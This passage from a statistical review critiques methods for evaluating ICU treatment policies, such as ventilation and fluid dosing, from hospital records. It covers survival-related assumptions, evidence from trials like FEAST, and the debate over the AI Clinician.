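Calculating a policy's score among always-survivors from hospital records requires monotonicity, principal ignorability and the usual conditions of off-policy evaluation, such as a record of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Clinical trials provide direct evidence on monotonicity. Researchers can assess most of the other assumptions only by working out what each would imply about very ill patients and judging whether that is believable.

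### Treatments that raised mortality

The difference in survival rates between treated and comparable untreated patients equals the share of patients the treatment protects minus the share it harms. Monotonicity assumes that the treatment harms no one, so it implies that treated patients survive at least as often as untreated ones. If clearly more patients die with a treatment than without it in a randomised trial, monotonicity is false for that treatment in that population, and the excess mortality is the minimum share of patients the treatment harmed.

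FEAST, a trial of rapid infusions of fluid, called boluses, in children with severe fever and poor circulation, is a clear example. In *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection*, Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of bolus with no bolus at hospitals in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. The monitoring committee stopped the trial early, after 3,141 of a planned 3,600 children. *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* gives the deaths within 48 hours.

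| Treatment | Children | Deaths within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin bolus | 1,050 | 111 (10.6%) |
| Saline bolus | 1,047 | 110 (10.5%) |
| No bolus | 1,044 | 76 (7.3%) |

The risk of death was 45% higher with a bolus (95% confidence interval 13% to 86%). The excess was 3.3 percentage points, so the best estimate is that at least 33 in every 1,000 children would have died with a bolus and lived without one. The number could be as high as 105 if boluses also saved 73 others. The gap was just as large after four weeks, so the boluses did not merely bring deaths forward by a few days. By then, 254 of 2,097 children with a bolus and 91 of 1,044 without one had died, according to *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children*.

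FEAST also weakens the usual argument for monotonicity in hospital records, which is that doctors would not give patients an inferior treatment. Before the trial, guidelines recommended boluses as lifesaving, so doctors who followed them in good faith were giving the inferior treatment. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* traces that advice largely to expert opinion, based on two case series at a single hospital. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* reports that the harm was consistent across hospitals and working diagnoses, so it was not limited to an unusual subgroup.

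A second trial, *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017), tested more intensive treatment in Zambian adults with sepsis and low blood pressure. The protocol combined early fluids, vasopressors and blood transfusion. *Fluids in sepsis*, a review, reports that patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid within six hours, compared with 2 litres under usual care. In hospital, 48.1% of patients on the protocol died, compared with 33% under usual care. The trial was small (209 patients, according to *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*), so a rough 95% interval for the increase in mortality is 2 to 28 percentage points.

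These results may not apply to a hospital in Boston, because the FEAST hospitals had no ventilators and most of the Zambian patients had HIV, as *Simplified sepsis protocol did not reduce mortality* (2017) reports. But trials in well-equipped units have produced similarly unexpected results. The NICE-SUGAR trial compared tight with looser control of blood sugar in about 6,100 intensive care patients. After 90 days, 27.5% of those under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those under looser control.

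None of these trials tested mechanical ventilation, the treatment that both Chu and colleagues and Park and colleagues studied. Monotonicity is plausible for patients who can barely breathe, since nearly all of them would die without a ventilator. It is less plausible for all patients with severe sepsis, because some can breathe unaided and a ventilator exposes them to lung injury and infection for little benefit. With repeated decisions, monotonicity must also hold for a patient who no longer needs the ventilator but stays on it for a second day.

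### When the average looks fine

A treatment that improves average survival can still harm some patients. Wang and colleagues re-analysed a trial of two drug combinations in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. After a year, 49.6% of the men on one combination were alive, compared with 38.9% on the other. Under their models, between 1% and 19% of the men would have died on the combination with better survival and lived on the other.

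They propose a weaker condition, called stochastic monotonicity, that allows for harmed patients. It requires only that, among patients with the same record, those who would survive one treatment are at least as likely as the rest to survive the other. With p(x, 1) and p(x, 0) again standing for the survival rates with and without treatment, let

κ(x) = [P(always-survivor | x) − p(x, 1)p(x, 0)] / [min{p(x, 1), p(x, 0)} − p(x, 1)p(x, 0)].

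κ is 0 if survival under the two treatments is unrelated, and 1 if as many patients as possible would survive both. Stochastic monotonicity means that κ is between 0 and 1, whichever treatment saves more lives. The FEAST results are compatible with this assumption. If we treat all the children as having the same record, the survival rates at 48 hours imply the following strata.

| κ | Always-survivors | Harmed by a bolus | Protected by a bolus |
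|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.2% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 89.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The trial data cannot determine which row is right, so an analyst has to repeat the calculation for several values of κ. The outcomes are also harder to interpret because some untreated survivors are now harmed patients, and the analyst needs an extra assumption about how those patients fare without treatment.

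### Who went on a ventilator

Hospital records can make a treatment look as bad as FEAST did. Chu and colleagues applied their method to 798 MIMIC-III patients who had sepsis and a SOFA score above 12 at the start, and counted deaths over 48 hours.

| Status at 48 hours | Ventilated | Not ventilated |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 199 | 41 |
| Alive, with a SOFA score | 244 | 129 |
| Censored | 53 | 132 |
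| Total | 496 | 302 |

Among uncensored patients, 45% of those who were ventilated died, compared with 24% of the others. A gap this large would refute monotonicity in a randomised trial, but not in hospital records, because doctors tend to ventilate the sickest patients. The two invented groups below produce almost the same overall survival rates as the records, even though ventilation improves the chance of survival in both groups.

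| Group | Share of ventilated patients | Share of unventilated patients | Survive if ventilated | Survive if not | Mean function of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 30% | 84% | 90% | 85% | 70 |
| Severely ill | 70% | 16% | 40% | 30% | 30 |

An analyst cannot discover that ventilation helps unless the record shows which group each patient belongs to. In this example ventilation has no effect on anyone's function, so every policy should have the same always-survivor value. But the severely ill make up half of the ventilated survivors and only 6% of the unventilated ones, so mean function is 49.6 among ventilated survivors and 67.5 among unventilated survivors. If the record didn't show each patient's group, the method would estimate that ventilation lowers always-survivors' function by about 18 points.

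The method therefore relies on the assumption that the covariates account for the whole survival gap and any related gap in outcomes. Chu and colleagues used seven covariates: age, weight, temperature, blood glucose, white blood cell count, and urea nitrogen and creatinine, which measure kidney function. None of them describes breathing or blood oxygen, which are among the main reasons to put someone on a ventilator. Park and colleagues used almost the same list for their patients, whose starting SOFA scores were above 8, and added the SOFA score itself. Adding the score helps, but it does not show which organs are failing. A patient with failing lungs can have the same score as one with a failing liver, and a doctor would be much more likely to ventilate the first.

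The weight for ventilated survivors, p(x, 0) / p(x, 1), is supposed to be the share of them who are always-survivors, so a value above 1 is a warning sign that the covariates are inadequate. With the overall survival rates from the real counts, the weight is 0.76 / 0.55, or 1.38. Adjusting for seven covariates may bring it below 1 for most patients, but Chu and colleagues do not report whether it did. Wang and colleagues model the ratio directly and restrict it to values between 0 and 1. This keeps the calculation consistent, but it does not make monotonicity true or supply the missing covariates.

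Adding measures of breathing would create a different problem. Chu and colleagues assume that doctors will ventilate some patients with any given record and not others. But if the record includes blood oxygen and breathing rate, some records will describe patients whom almost every doctor would ventilate, and others will describe patients whom almost no doctor would. The analyst will then have few or no comparable patients who were treated the other way. Comparable patients are easier to find with only seven covariates because the record leaves out some of the differences between patients.

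The methods also assume that ventilation is a single treatment that affects only the patient who gets it. Park and colleagues consider this reasonable because one patient's sepsis is unlikely to affect how severe another's is. But patients in the same unit share nurses, and ventilators can run at gentle or harsh settings for a few hours or a whole day. If doctors choose the settings based on the patient's condition, the value of "ventilation" also depends on those choices.

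### Patients who left the data alive

Nearly 44% of the unventilated patients were censored, compared with 11% of the ventilated ones. Chu and colleagues assume that censored patients have the same chance of survival as other patients with the same record and treatment. But they count a patient as censored only if the patient "did not die within the first 48 hours" and has no SOFA score, so all 185 censored patients were alive at 48 hours. Under this definition, the assumption can hold only if nobody with a comparable record died. Park and colleagues define censoring the same way and make a similar assumption.

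If the censored patients were alive, 40% of ventilated patients died, compared with 14% of the others. The survival gap then grows from 21 percentage points to 26, so the covariates must account for a larger difference. The method would also underestimate how many patients would survive untreated, because it calculates survival rates only from uncensored patients. In the raw counts, 76% of uncensored unventilated patients lived, but the rate rises to 86% if the censored patients are counted as survivors.

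This error is easy to fix. The survival model can include the censored patients as survivors, so that the censoring correction applies only to their missing SOFA scores. The missing scores are harder to deal with, because patients may have no score because they recovered quickly and left intensive care. Suppose the 129 unventilated survivors with a score averaged 10 and the 132 without one would have averaged 6. The true average would be about 8, but the method would use 10 unless the covariates predicted who recovered. This would make going without a ventilator look worse than it is.

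### How well rescued patients recover

Principal ignorability requires that protected patients, those whom the ventilator saves, end up with the same organ function, on average, as always-survivors with the same record. Chu and colleagues admit that prior knowledge may not easily justify this, and their criticism of the standard methods is another reason to doubt it. Those methods assume that patients who died would have had the same outcomes as survivors with the same record and treatment. Chu and colleagues consider this unlikely because death implies that a patient's underlying health has deteriorated. Protected patients are also so ill that they would have died without the ventilator, which keeps them alive but does not undo the damage that put them in danger.

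Principal ignorability is harder to defend when the outcome is the SOFA score, because sepsis usually kills through organ failure, which the score measures. Any unrecorded difference in illness between protected patients and always-survivors is therefore likely to affect the score too. The assumption would be easier to believe for an outcome that had little to do with the cause of death.

The difference could occasionally be reversed. A young patient with pneumonia might die within hours without a ventilator but recover fully with one, while an older always-survivor might have kidneys that were already failing slowly.

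Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021), in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding*, reject principal ignorability in a study where the biology is better understood. They studied relapse in 1,161 leukemia patients who received stem cells from either a fully matched sibling or a half-matched relative. Cells from a half-matched donor are more likely to attack the patient's body, which can be fatal, but the same attack suppresses the leukemia. The process that determines who survives therefore also affects who relapses. Deng and colleagues call the failure of principal ignorability the key obstacle to estimating effects among always-survivors.

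If the assumption is false, the error in the always-survivors' estimated mean outcome with treatment is the share of treated survivors who are protected, multiplied by the difference in mean outcome between protected patients and always-survivors. For example, if 20% of ventilated survivors are protected and their SOFA scores average 3 points worse than the always-survivors', the error is 0.6 points. If half are protected, it is 1.5 points. The assumption is therefore fairly safe when a treatment rarely saves anyone, but it becomes riskier as the treatment saves more patients.

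### The second day's record

For two decisions, Park and colleagues also need the assumption about second records described earlier, which their preprint lists as Assumption 4. It implies that, once the first record and the treatments are known, the second record cannot help to predict who will survive. For any treatment sequence,

P(S₂ = 1 | X₁, X₂, S₁ = 1) = P(S₂ = 1 | X₁, S₁ = 1),

where S₁ and S₂ indicate survival of the two periods and X₁ and X₂ are the two records. In the MIMIC-III analysis, X₂ includes the SOFA score after the first day. Take two patients who arrive in the same condition with a score of 10 and receive the same treatment. After a day, one has a score of 4 and the other 18. Assumption 4 requires that they be equally likely to survive the second day.

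I doubt that any intensive care doctor would accept Assumption 4. Other work on sepsis policies relies on the opposite assumption. Peng and colleagues, for example, built their reward from a network that predicts death from a patient's latest measurements. Park and colleagues' estimator also includes one model that predicts second-period survival from both records and another that predicts it from the first record alone. If Assumption 4 were true, the two models would give the same predictions.

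Unlike principal ignorability, Assumption 4 can be tested with hospital records if the assumptions about confounding and censoring hold. Assumption 4 is false if the second record improves predictions of survival among patients with the same first record and treatments.

For patients who went untreated in the first period, the analyst could avoid Assumption 4 by weighting each second record by the patient's chance of surviving untreated from that point on. In the earlier example, where the formula gave 64.2, this would give the correct value of 66.6. The weighting does not work for patients whom doctors ventilated in the first period, because the analyst would need to know how a patient's condition after a day on the ventilator relates to whether she would have survived without it, and nobody can observe both. For these patients the analyst must make some untestable assumption, though it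 need not be Assumption 4.

### What the sensitivity analyses cover

Researchers can instead ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the result. Chu and colleagues varied ρ, the ratio of protected patients' mean outcome to that of always-survivors, from 0.8 to 1.2. The estimated value of the best policy stayed between about −7.5 and −7.4, where −7.5 corresponds to a SOFA score of 7.5.

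They searched for a new best policy at each value of ρ, so this result doesn't show that the policy keeps recommending the same treatment for the same patients, which is what a doctor would want to know. If a higher ratio makes ventilation look worse for some patients, the search can select a policy that doesn't ventilate them, and the value may hardly change.

The range is also narrow. If always-survivors with a certain record have an average SOFA score of 7 on the ventilator, a ratio of 1.2 gives protected patients a score of 8.4. A gap of more than 1.4 points seems quite possible for people who would have died without the ventilator. The same ratio also implies different gaps on different scales. If the analyst scored function as 24 minus the SOFA score, those always-survivors would have 17 points, and a ratio of 0.8 would give protected patients 13.6, a gap of 3.4 SOFA points. Varying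 the gap itself would be clearer.

The check also relies on monotonicity. When ρ is 1.2 and fitted survival is 76% with ventilation and 55% without, the correction multiplies the ventilated survivors' mean by 0.95. Since the outcome is the negative SOFA score, this makes always-survivors look healthier than the average survivor, as expected. If the fitted rates are reversed, as in the raw counts, the factor is 1.08 and always-survivors look sicker. When the data include both kinds of patient, the estimate can seem stable only because the two corrections partly cancel.

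*Doubly robust estimation and sensitivity analysis with outcomes truncated by death* (Tong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides sensitivity methods for effects among always-survivors in trials with more than two treatments, which could be useful for comparing several doses of fluid. The main estimators also require monotonicity and principal ignorability, but the sensitivity methods cover violations of the key assumptions. The methods were designed for randomized trials, so an analyst with hospital records would still have to explain why the ventilated patients died so much more often.

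### Substitution variables

Wang and colleagues replace principal ignorability with an assumption that requires a baseline measurement called a substitution variable. This variable must help predict which treated survivors are always-survivors, but have no other connection to their outcomes once the analyst accounts for the remaining covariates.

Suppose such a variable divides ventilated survivors into two groups. Under monotonicity, the survival rates show that 80% of the first group are always-survivors and 50% of the second. The groups have mean functions of 54 and 45. If L is the always-survivors' mean and P the protected patients' mean, then

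0.8L + 0.2P = 54,

0.5L + 0.5P = 45.

The solution is L = 60 and P = 30. Principal ignorability is false here, because it would make the two groups' means equal. A substitution variable can therefore provide evidence against principal ignorability, and Deng and colleagues propose a formal test based on a similar comparison.

The result is sensitive to small errors, especially when the variable predicts the strata poorly. If the variable also directly lowers the second group's function by 3 points, the estimate of L rises from 60 to 62. If the second group contains 70% always-survivors instead of 50%, the same 3-point error raises the estimate to 66. Wang and colleagues also offer a version in which the variable may affect the outcome directly, as long as the effect is the same in each stratum and under both treatments.

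In the prostate cancer trial, Wang and colleagues used the men's quality of life at the start as the substitution variable and its change over a year as the outcome. An earlier analysis, which assumed that survival and quality of life had no common causes, had estimated that the combination with better survival raised quality of life among always-survivors by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.8 to 13.6). After adjusting for age, pain and other possible common causes, Wang and colleagues estimated 3.1 points (interval −15.2 to 22.6) in one version and 2.7 points (−4.0 to 10.8) in the other. Both intervals include zero, so the apparent benefit was no longer clear.

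Deng and colleagues extend the approach to records that omit some of the reasons for treatment, which is the main worry with the ventilation data. The extension still assumes monotonicity, and it limits the estimated effect to people who survived on the treatment with lower survival. In intensive care, the method could indicate whether unventilated survivors would have done better on a ventilator, but not how a policy would work for everyone.

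For the leukemia patients, they used age as the substitution variable, since older patients are more likely to die after a transplant but apparently no more likely to relapse. They estimated that the relapse rate was 12.9 percentage points higher with a matched sibling donor, with an interval from −12.4 to 38.2. They attribute the wide interval to age probably being a weak substitution variable.

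Age would be a poor choice of variable for ventilation. Deng and colleagues require that, among patients who would die without the better treatment, the variable not predict who would survive with it. Older patients are probably harder to save with a ventilator, and their organs may recover more slowly. Blood pressure and kidney measurements have similar problems because they reflect how ill the patient is overall. A suitable variable would have to predict who can survive without a ventilator, but not which of the other patients a ventilator can save, and have little to do with how well organs recover.

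## What tests on hospital records can and cannot show

Three studies have tried always-survivor methods on hospital records. Chu and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Huang and Jiang each used MIMIC-III records of patients with sepsis to learn a policy for deciding whom to put on a ventilator.

| | Chu and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Huang and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 798 | 1,821 | 1,429 |
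| SOFA score at the start | above 12 | above 8 | above 10 |
| Ventilation decisions | one | two | one |
| Outcome | SOFA score at 48 hours | SOFA score after the second period | whether the SOFA score at 48 hours was no worse than at the start |
| Covariates on breathing or blood oxygen | none | none | blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied |
| Recorded deaths | 240 | about 20 at most | not separated from missing scores |
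| Test on held-back patients | 50 random splits | 50 random splits | none reported |

### Judging a policy with the estimator that chose it

Chu and colleagues learned two policies from a random half of their patients, one by maximising the multiply robust estimate of the always-survivor value and the other by maximising the standard doubly robust estimate. They estimated the always-survivor value of both policies on the other half, and compared each with the highest value that any linear rule could reach there. Over 50 random splits, the first policy came closer to that maximum on average and varied less. Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test with two decisions, and their multiply robust policy also came closer.

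However, both studies also used the multiply robust estimator to score the policies on the held-back patients. One policy was chosen to do well on that estimator and the other to do well on a different one, so a win for the second would have been surprising. The result does show that the search works, because a policy that scores well on some patients also tends to score well on others. It can't show that the always-survivor value is the right thing to maximise, and in the 1,000-patient example the same test would favour ventilating no one.

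Holding back patients protects against chance patterns, but not against errors that both halves share. In the earlier example where the record did not show who was severely ill, the method wrongly estimated that ventilation lowered function by about 18 points. Each random half of those patients would have roughly the same mix, so ventilating no one would appear to beat ventilating everyone by about 18 points in split after split. Fifty splits also reuse the same patients, so they don't confirm the result 50 separate times.

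The test scores depend on few outcomes. Only 373 of Chu and colleagues' patients survived and had a score, so each half had about 187. The value of ventilating everyone would be estimated from about 122 outcomes in the test half, and the value of ventilating no one from about 65. The maximum used for comparison came from a search over eight coefficients on the same test patients, so it partly reflects noise and probably makes both policies look further from the best than they are.

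Neither published comparison includes clinicians' own decisions or the simple policies of ventilating everyone or no one. Readers therefore can't tell whether the learned policies would have done better than the clinicians, even for always-survivors.

### A study of truncation by death with few deaths

Park and colleagues developed their method because 15% of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III die before their outcome can be measured. Yet the survival rate in the data they analysed was 98.9%, even though they had selected patients with high SOFA scores. The paper does not explain the difference, but censoring is one possible cause. It affected 51.6% of patients and applied to those whose charts ran up to or past the time of discharge. Hospitals also record a discharge time for patients who die there, so some patients who died may have been counted as censored instead of dead.

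Because so few patients died, the estimated chance of surviving untreated is probably close to 1 for most patients, so the always-survivor weights would hardly differ between patients. The multiply robust and standard estimators would then estimate almost the same average. The way the estimators handle death is probably not why one policy scored better than the other in this test.

The low death rate also weakens the study's sensitivity analysis. Park and colleagues let the outcomes of protected patients differ from those of always-survivors by a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Their estimates changed by at most 12%, and they concluded that the method is not sensitive to violations of principal ignorability. But if the models estimate that few patients are protected, varying those patients' outcomes cannot change the results much. A 12% change is about one point on a SOFA score of 8, which could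 matter when the policies being compared are close.

They also varied the balance between patients who would live if treated early and patients who would live if treated late. They tried only values that favour the late group, although they cite evidence that earlier ventilation saves more lives, which would favour the early group.

The timing of the measurements can also bias the results. Each of the two periods covered seven four-hour blocks. The covariates came from the first block, but a patient counted as ventilated if she was on a ventilator at any time in the period. Suppose a patient is stable at first, gets much worse ten hours later and is put on a ventilator for that reason. The analysis compares her with other patients who were stable at the start, most of whom stayed stable, so her decline looks like an effect of ventilation. The bias can instead make ventilation look better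 for survival, because a patient who dies in the first few hours has less time to be put on a ventilator.

The learned policy tended to ventilate older and heavier patients at the first decision and hardly anyone at the second. Park and colleagues suggest that sepsis needs rapid treatment, followed by caution because ventilators carry risks. The data would look much the same if doctors ventilated patients in the second period because they were failing to recover. Sedation may also make ventilation just before the final score look harmful. A sedated patient responds less on the Glasgow Coma Scale and can receive up to 4 SOFA points for the brain, even if the brain is healthy.

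Park and colleagues justify the assumption that their data include every reason for treatment by citing their choice of covariates and the data processing they took from the AI Clinician. Even careful processing can't add measurements that are missing from the database.

### A policy that mostly follows its benchmark

Huang and Jiang adjusted for better covariates: age, the SOFA score, creatinine, the Glasgow Coma Scale and blood oxygen. Clinicians had ventilated 861 of the 1,429 patients. The learned policy depended almost entirely on the benchmark.

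| Benchmark | Never ventilate | Follow the benchmark | Always ventilate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate no one | 1,377 | | 52 |
| Ventilate a random 50% | 37 | 1,338 | 54 |
| Ventilate a random 90% | 37 | 1,200 | 192 |
| Clinicians' estimated practice | 37 | 1,335 | 57 |
| Ventilate everyone | 28 | | 1,401 |

When the benchmark is clinicians' practice, the policy gives its own recommendation for 94 patients (7%) and follows what clinicians tended to do with similar patients for the rest. Reporting this policy is more honest than reporting a complete one whose recommendations depend on principal ignorability, but it gives a hospital little to act on.

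For every benchmark, Huang and Jiang estimate that the learned policy raises the share of always-survivors doing well by at least 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points. They calculated these gains from the same fitted models they used to choose the policy, and report no confidence intervals for them. An algorithm that picks the patients with the largest predicted benefit will also tend to pick patients whose benefit the model overestimates.

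The size of the gains suggests that this happened. Against a benchmark of ventilating no one, the whole gain of 2.7 points comes from ventilating 52 patients, or 3.6% of the total. If those patients were as likely as the rest to be always-survivors, ventilation would have to raise the share of them doing well by about 74 percentage points. That is the worst case under the bounds, but such a large effect on SOFA scores is hard to believe.

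Huang and Jiang also use an unusual definition of survival, counting patients as survivors only if they were alive at 48 hours and had a recorded SOFA score. A patient who recovered quickly and left intensive care without a score therefore counts as dead. Chu and colleagues' counts, from an overlapping but sicker group, show how much this definition can matter.

| How to count living patients without a score | Survival if ventilated | Survival if not ventilated |
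|---|---|---|
| As alive | 60% | 86% |
| As dead | 49% | 43% |

With the second definition, ventilation appears to save lives. Some of the apparent benefit comes from patients who stay in intensive care long enough to receive a score. If the same happened in Huang and Jiang's data, their survival floor would partly reward a policy for keeping patients in intensive care.

All three policies could choose only whether to ventilate, and this kind of restriction can distort what an algorithm learns. Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm that could decide only when to intubate, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When they let it choose fluids and vasopressors too, the overuse disappeared.

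### How withholding treatment can look best

The other problems affect off-policy evaluation in general, regardless of whether the outcome is survival or function and which patients' outcomes are counted. They are easiest to see with a policy of giving no treatment.

Suppose 1,000 patients each face five treatment decisions. Half are mildly ill and half are severely ill. At each decision, clinicians leave 90% of the mildly ill untreated but only 20% of the severely ill. Mortality among the mildly ill is 5% with or without treatment. Among the severely ill, it is 40% under clinicians' care and would be 60% if nobody ever treated them. Overall mortality is therefore 22.5% under clinicians and would be 32.5% under a policy of never treating.

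To evaluate that policy by weighting, the analyst keeps only the patients who went untreated at all five decisions. About 295 of the mildly ill did, but the expected number among the severely ill is only 0.16. Most datasets of this size will therefore contain no severely ill patient who was never treated, and the estimated mortality under the policy will be about 5%. Never treating anyone will then look far better than the clinicians' care, even though it would cause 100 more deaths.

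In about one dataset in seven, a severely ill patient goes untreated throughout. That patient gets a weight of 3,125, while each mildly ill patient gets 1.7. The estimated mortality is 87% if the severely ill patient dies and below 1% if the patient lives. The analyst in this example has every relevant covariate and knows exactly how often clinicians treat each kind of patient, so the failure comes only from the lack of comparable patients. Estimating the always-survivor value also requires these untreated patients, because their survival determines its weights.

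Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 80% of the patients in a real dataset, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Under one common weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat the learned policy, the clinicians and a policy of random doses. A doubly robust estimator put the learned policy ahead instead, but it relied on a model whose estimates were already too optimistic. The estimates for all the policies were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

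The test sets contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Those patients had shorter stays, which averaged 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The three ventilation studies are less exposed to this problem because they considered only one or two decisions.

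### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors, trained to maximise 90-day survival. Within months of its publication, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a critical re-analysis, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In most of their repetitions, a policy of giving neither scored higher than the clinicians' treatment.

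The AI Clinician's developers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well, and explained that the weighted estimate for such a policy uses only the healthiest patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a fraction of the original patients and a different model, so the result could not show whether the AI Clinician was reproducible. They also thought it a mistake to leave out patients who never received one of the drugs, because deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest parts of treatment.

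Those are fair objections to the re-analysis as a replication. The reply is weaker on whether the AI Clinician's own score could be inflated. Komorowski and colleagues argue that if the estimate favoured untreated patients, the AI Clinician would have learned to recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They add that doctors' practice is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician is, yet doctors' practice had the lowest score of the three.

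The estimate for clinicians uses all patients, so it involves no selection. For any other policy, the estimate depends on the patients whose treatment happened to match it, and these patients can be unrepresentative even if the policy recommends plenty of drugs. The 25 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study are an example. Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote that study.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time, so most recommendations had some precedent. When the researchers simulated patients under clinicians' own decisions, the model predicted 22.47% mortality, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce what happened under the clinicians, but not what would happen under a policy that treats patients differently, where confounding would cause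 errors.

*Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which presents a method for having clinicians review individual patients, notes that researchers had found high scores for no-drug policies with the same evaluation methods they used to justify learned ones. This suggests also scoring policies that give no treatment or choose doses at random. If either scores higher than the clinicians, a learned policy's higher score is not good evidence that it would help anyone.

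### Lower mortality when doctors agree with the policy

Some studies avoid weighting and look at how mortality varies with the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. The graph of mortality against this gap is U-shaped, which seems to suggest that following the policy saves lives.

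Gottesman and colleagues drew such curves for their own learned policy, for random doses, and for no treatment. All three were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that recommends low doses will appear to agree with doctors about the patients who survive. The dose categories also make nearly every policy look like a low-dose policy. The researchers divided the doses above zero into four equally common groups, but a few doses were so large that the typical dose in all but the top group was close to zero by comparison. A random policy therefore recommends a relatively low dose most of the time.

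The similar comparison in OVISS, the vasopressin study, adjusted for differences between patients, so it is better than an unadjusted curve if the researchers recorded the differences that mattered.

### Reasons that never reach the record

According to the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the core problem in intensive care is that the sickest patients receive different treatment and the record only partly explains why.

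In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) learned policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave these patients the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the learning algorithm and the way they combined several models. One explanation is that families, after talking with the doctors, had decided to stop extraordinary measures. The researchers say such decisions are common, but their data did not include them.

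If a record omits the family's decision to end treatment, it shows only that a doctor stopped the drug and the patient died, so stopping looks deadly. The same can happen when doctors remove a ventilator at a family's request. This is the opposite of the usual bias, in which treatment looks deadly because sicker patients get more of it. An analyst who knows only that some reasons are missing therefore can't tell whether the error favours treatment or withholding it.

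Analysts also have to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and small errors multiply over a stay. If a model estimates the probability of each choice at 45% when it is really 50%, the weight given to the patient's record is 11% too large after one decision, 23% too large after two, and almost four times the correct value after thirteen.

Gottesman and colleagues still think hospital records are valuable for more modest aims. They recommend studying policies close to what doctors already do, checking how many patients an estimate depends on, and letting a policy suggest several reasonable treatments instead of one. A policy that suggests several treatments matches more of the recorded stays and leaves the final choice to the doctor.

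### From old records to new patients

A policy that scored well on past patients in Boston may fail elsewhere. Park and colleagues describe two studies of sepsis policies that reached different conclusions. Nauka and colleagues (2025) judged trained models inadequate for use in practice, because missing data and uncertain diagnoses made the models unpredictable. Festor and colleagues (2022), who include developers of the AI Clinician, found that it recommended fewer hazardous decisions than human clinicians did, even when data were missing.

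Both findings could be right, because a model can avoid the decisions that experts consider dangerous and still behave erratically when nobody is sure whether the patient has sepsis. Neither finding shows whether patients would live longer or recover better if doctors followed the model.

Komorowski and colleagues agree that records can't settle this. They describe the AI Clinician as nowhere near ready to be a medical device and say it needs prospective testing on new patients before doctors use it. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the evidence required should depend on how immediate and irreversible an action is. An algorithm that suggests ideas for research needs less evidence than one that advises a doctor, and one that controls a device needs the most.

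A trial could randomly assign patients to the learned policy or to usual care, which would remove the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20%, for example, it would need about 8,400 patients, several times as many as any of the three always-survivor studies had.

Different patients might survive in the two groups of a randomised trial, so randomisation would not solve the problem of measuring function. A trial also would not directly check an always-survivor value estimated from records. Suppose a trial in the 1,000-patient example compares ventilating only the severely ill with ventilating everyone, and each patient's outcome under both policies is known.

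| Whose function counts | Patients | Ventilate only the severely ill | Ventilate everyone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 500 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Patients who would live under both policies | 660 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 6.1 |
| All survivors of each policy | 660 or 700 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 5 |

The second group includes 160 protected patients, because both policies ventilate the severely ill. These patients have an outcome under both policies, so there is no reason to leave them out when comparing the two. The only reason they aren't always-survivors is that they would die if the hospital ventilated no one, a third policy that the trial doesn't test. None of the three differences shows that 40 more patients die when the hospital ventilates only the severely ill, so a trial would have to report deaths separately.

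The trial of vasopressin timing in Utah and Idaho avoids these difficulties because its primary outcome is death. But it compares two fixed rules for when to start the drug, so it can't show whether an algorithm should choose the start time for each patient.
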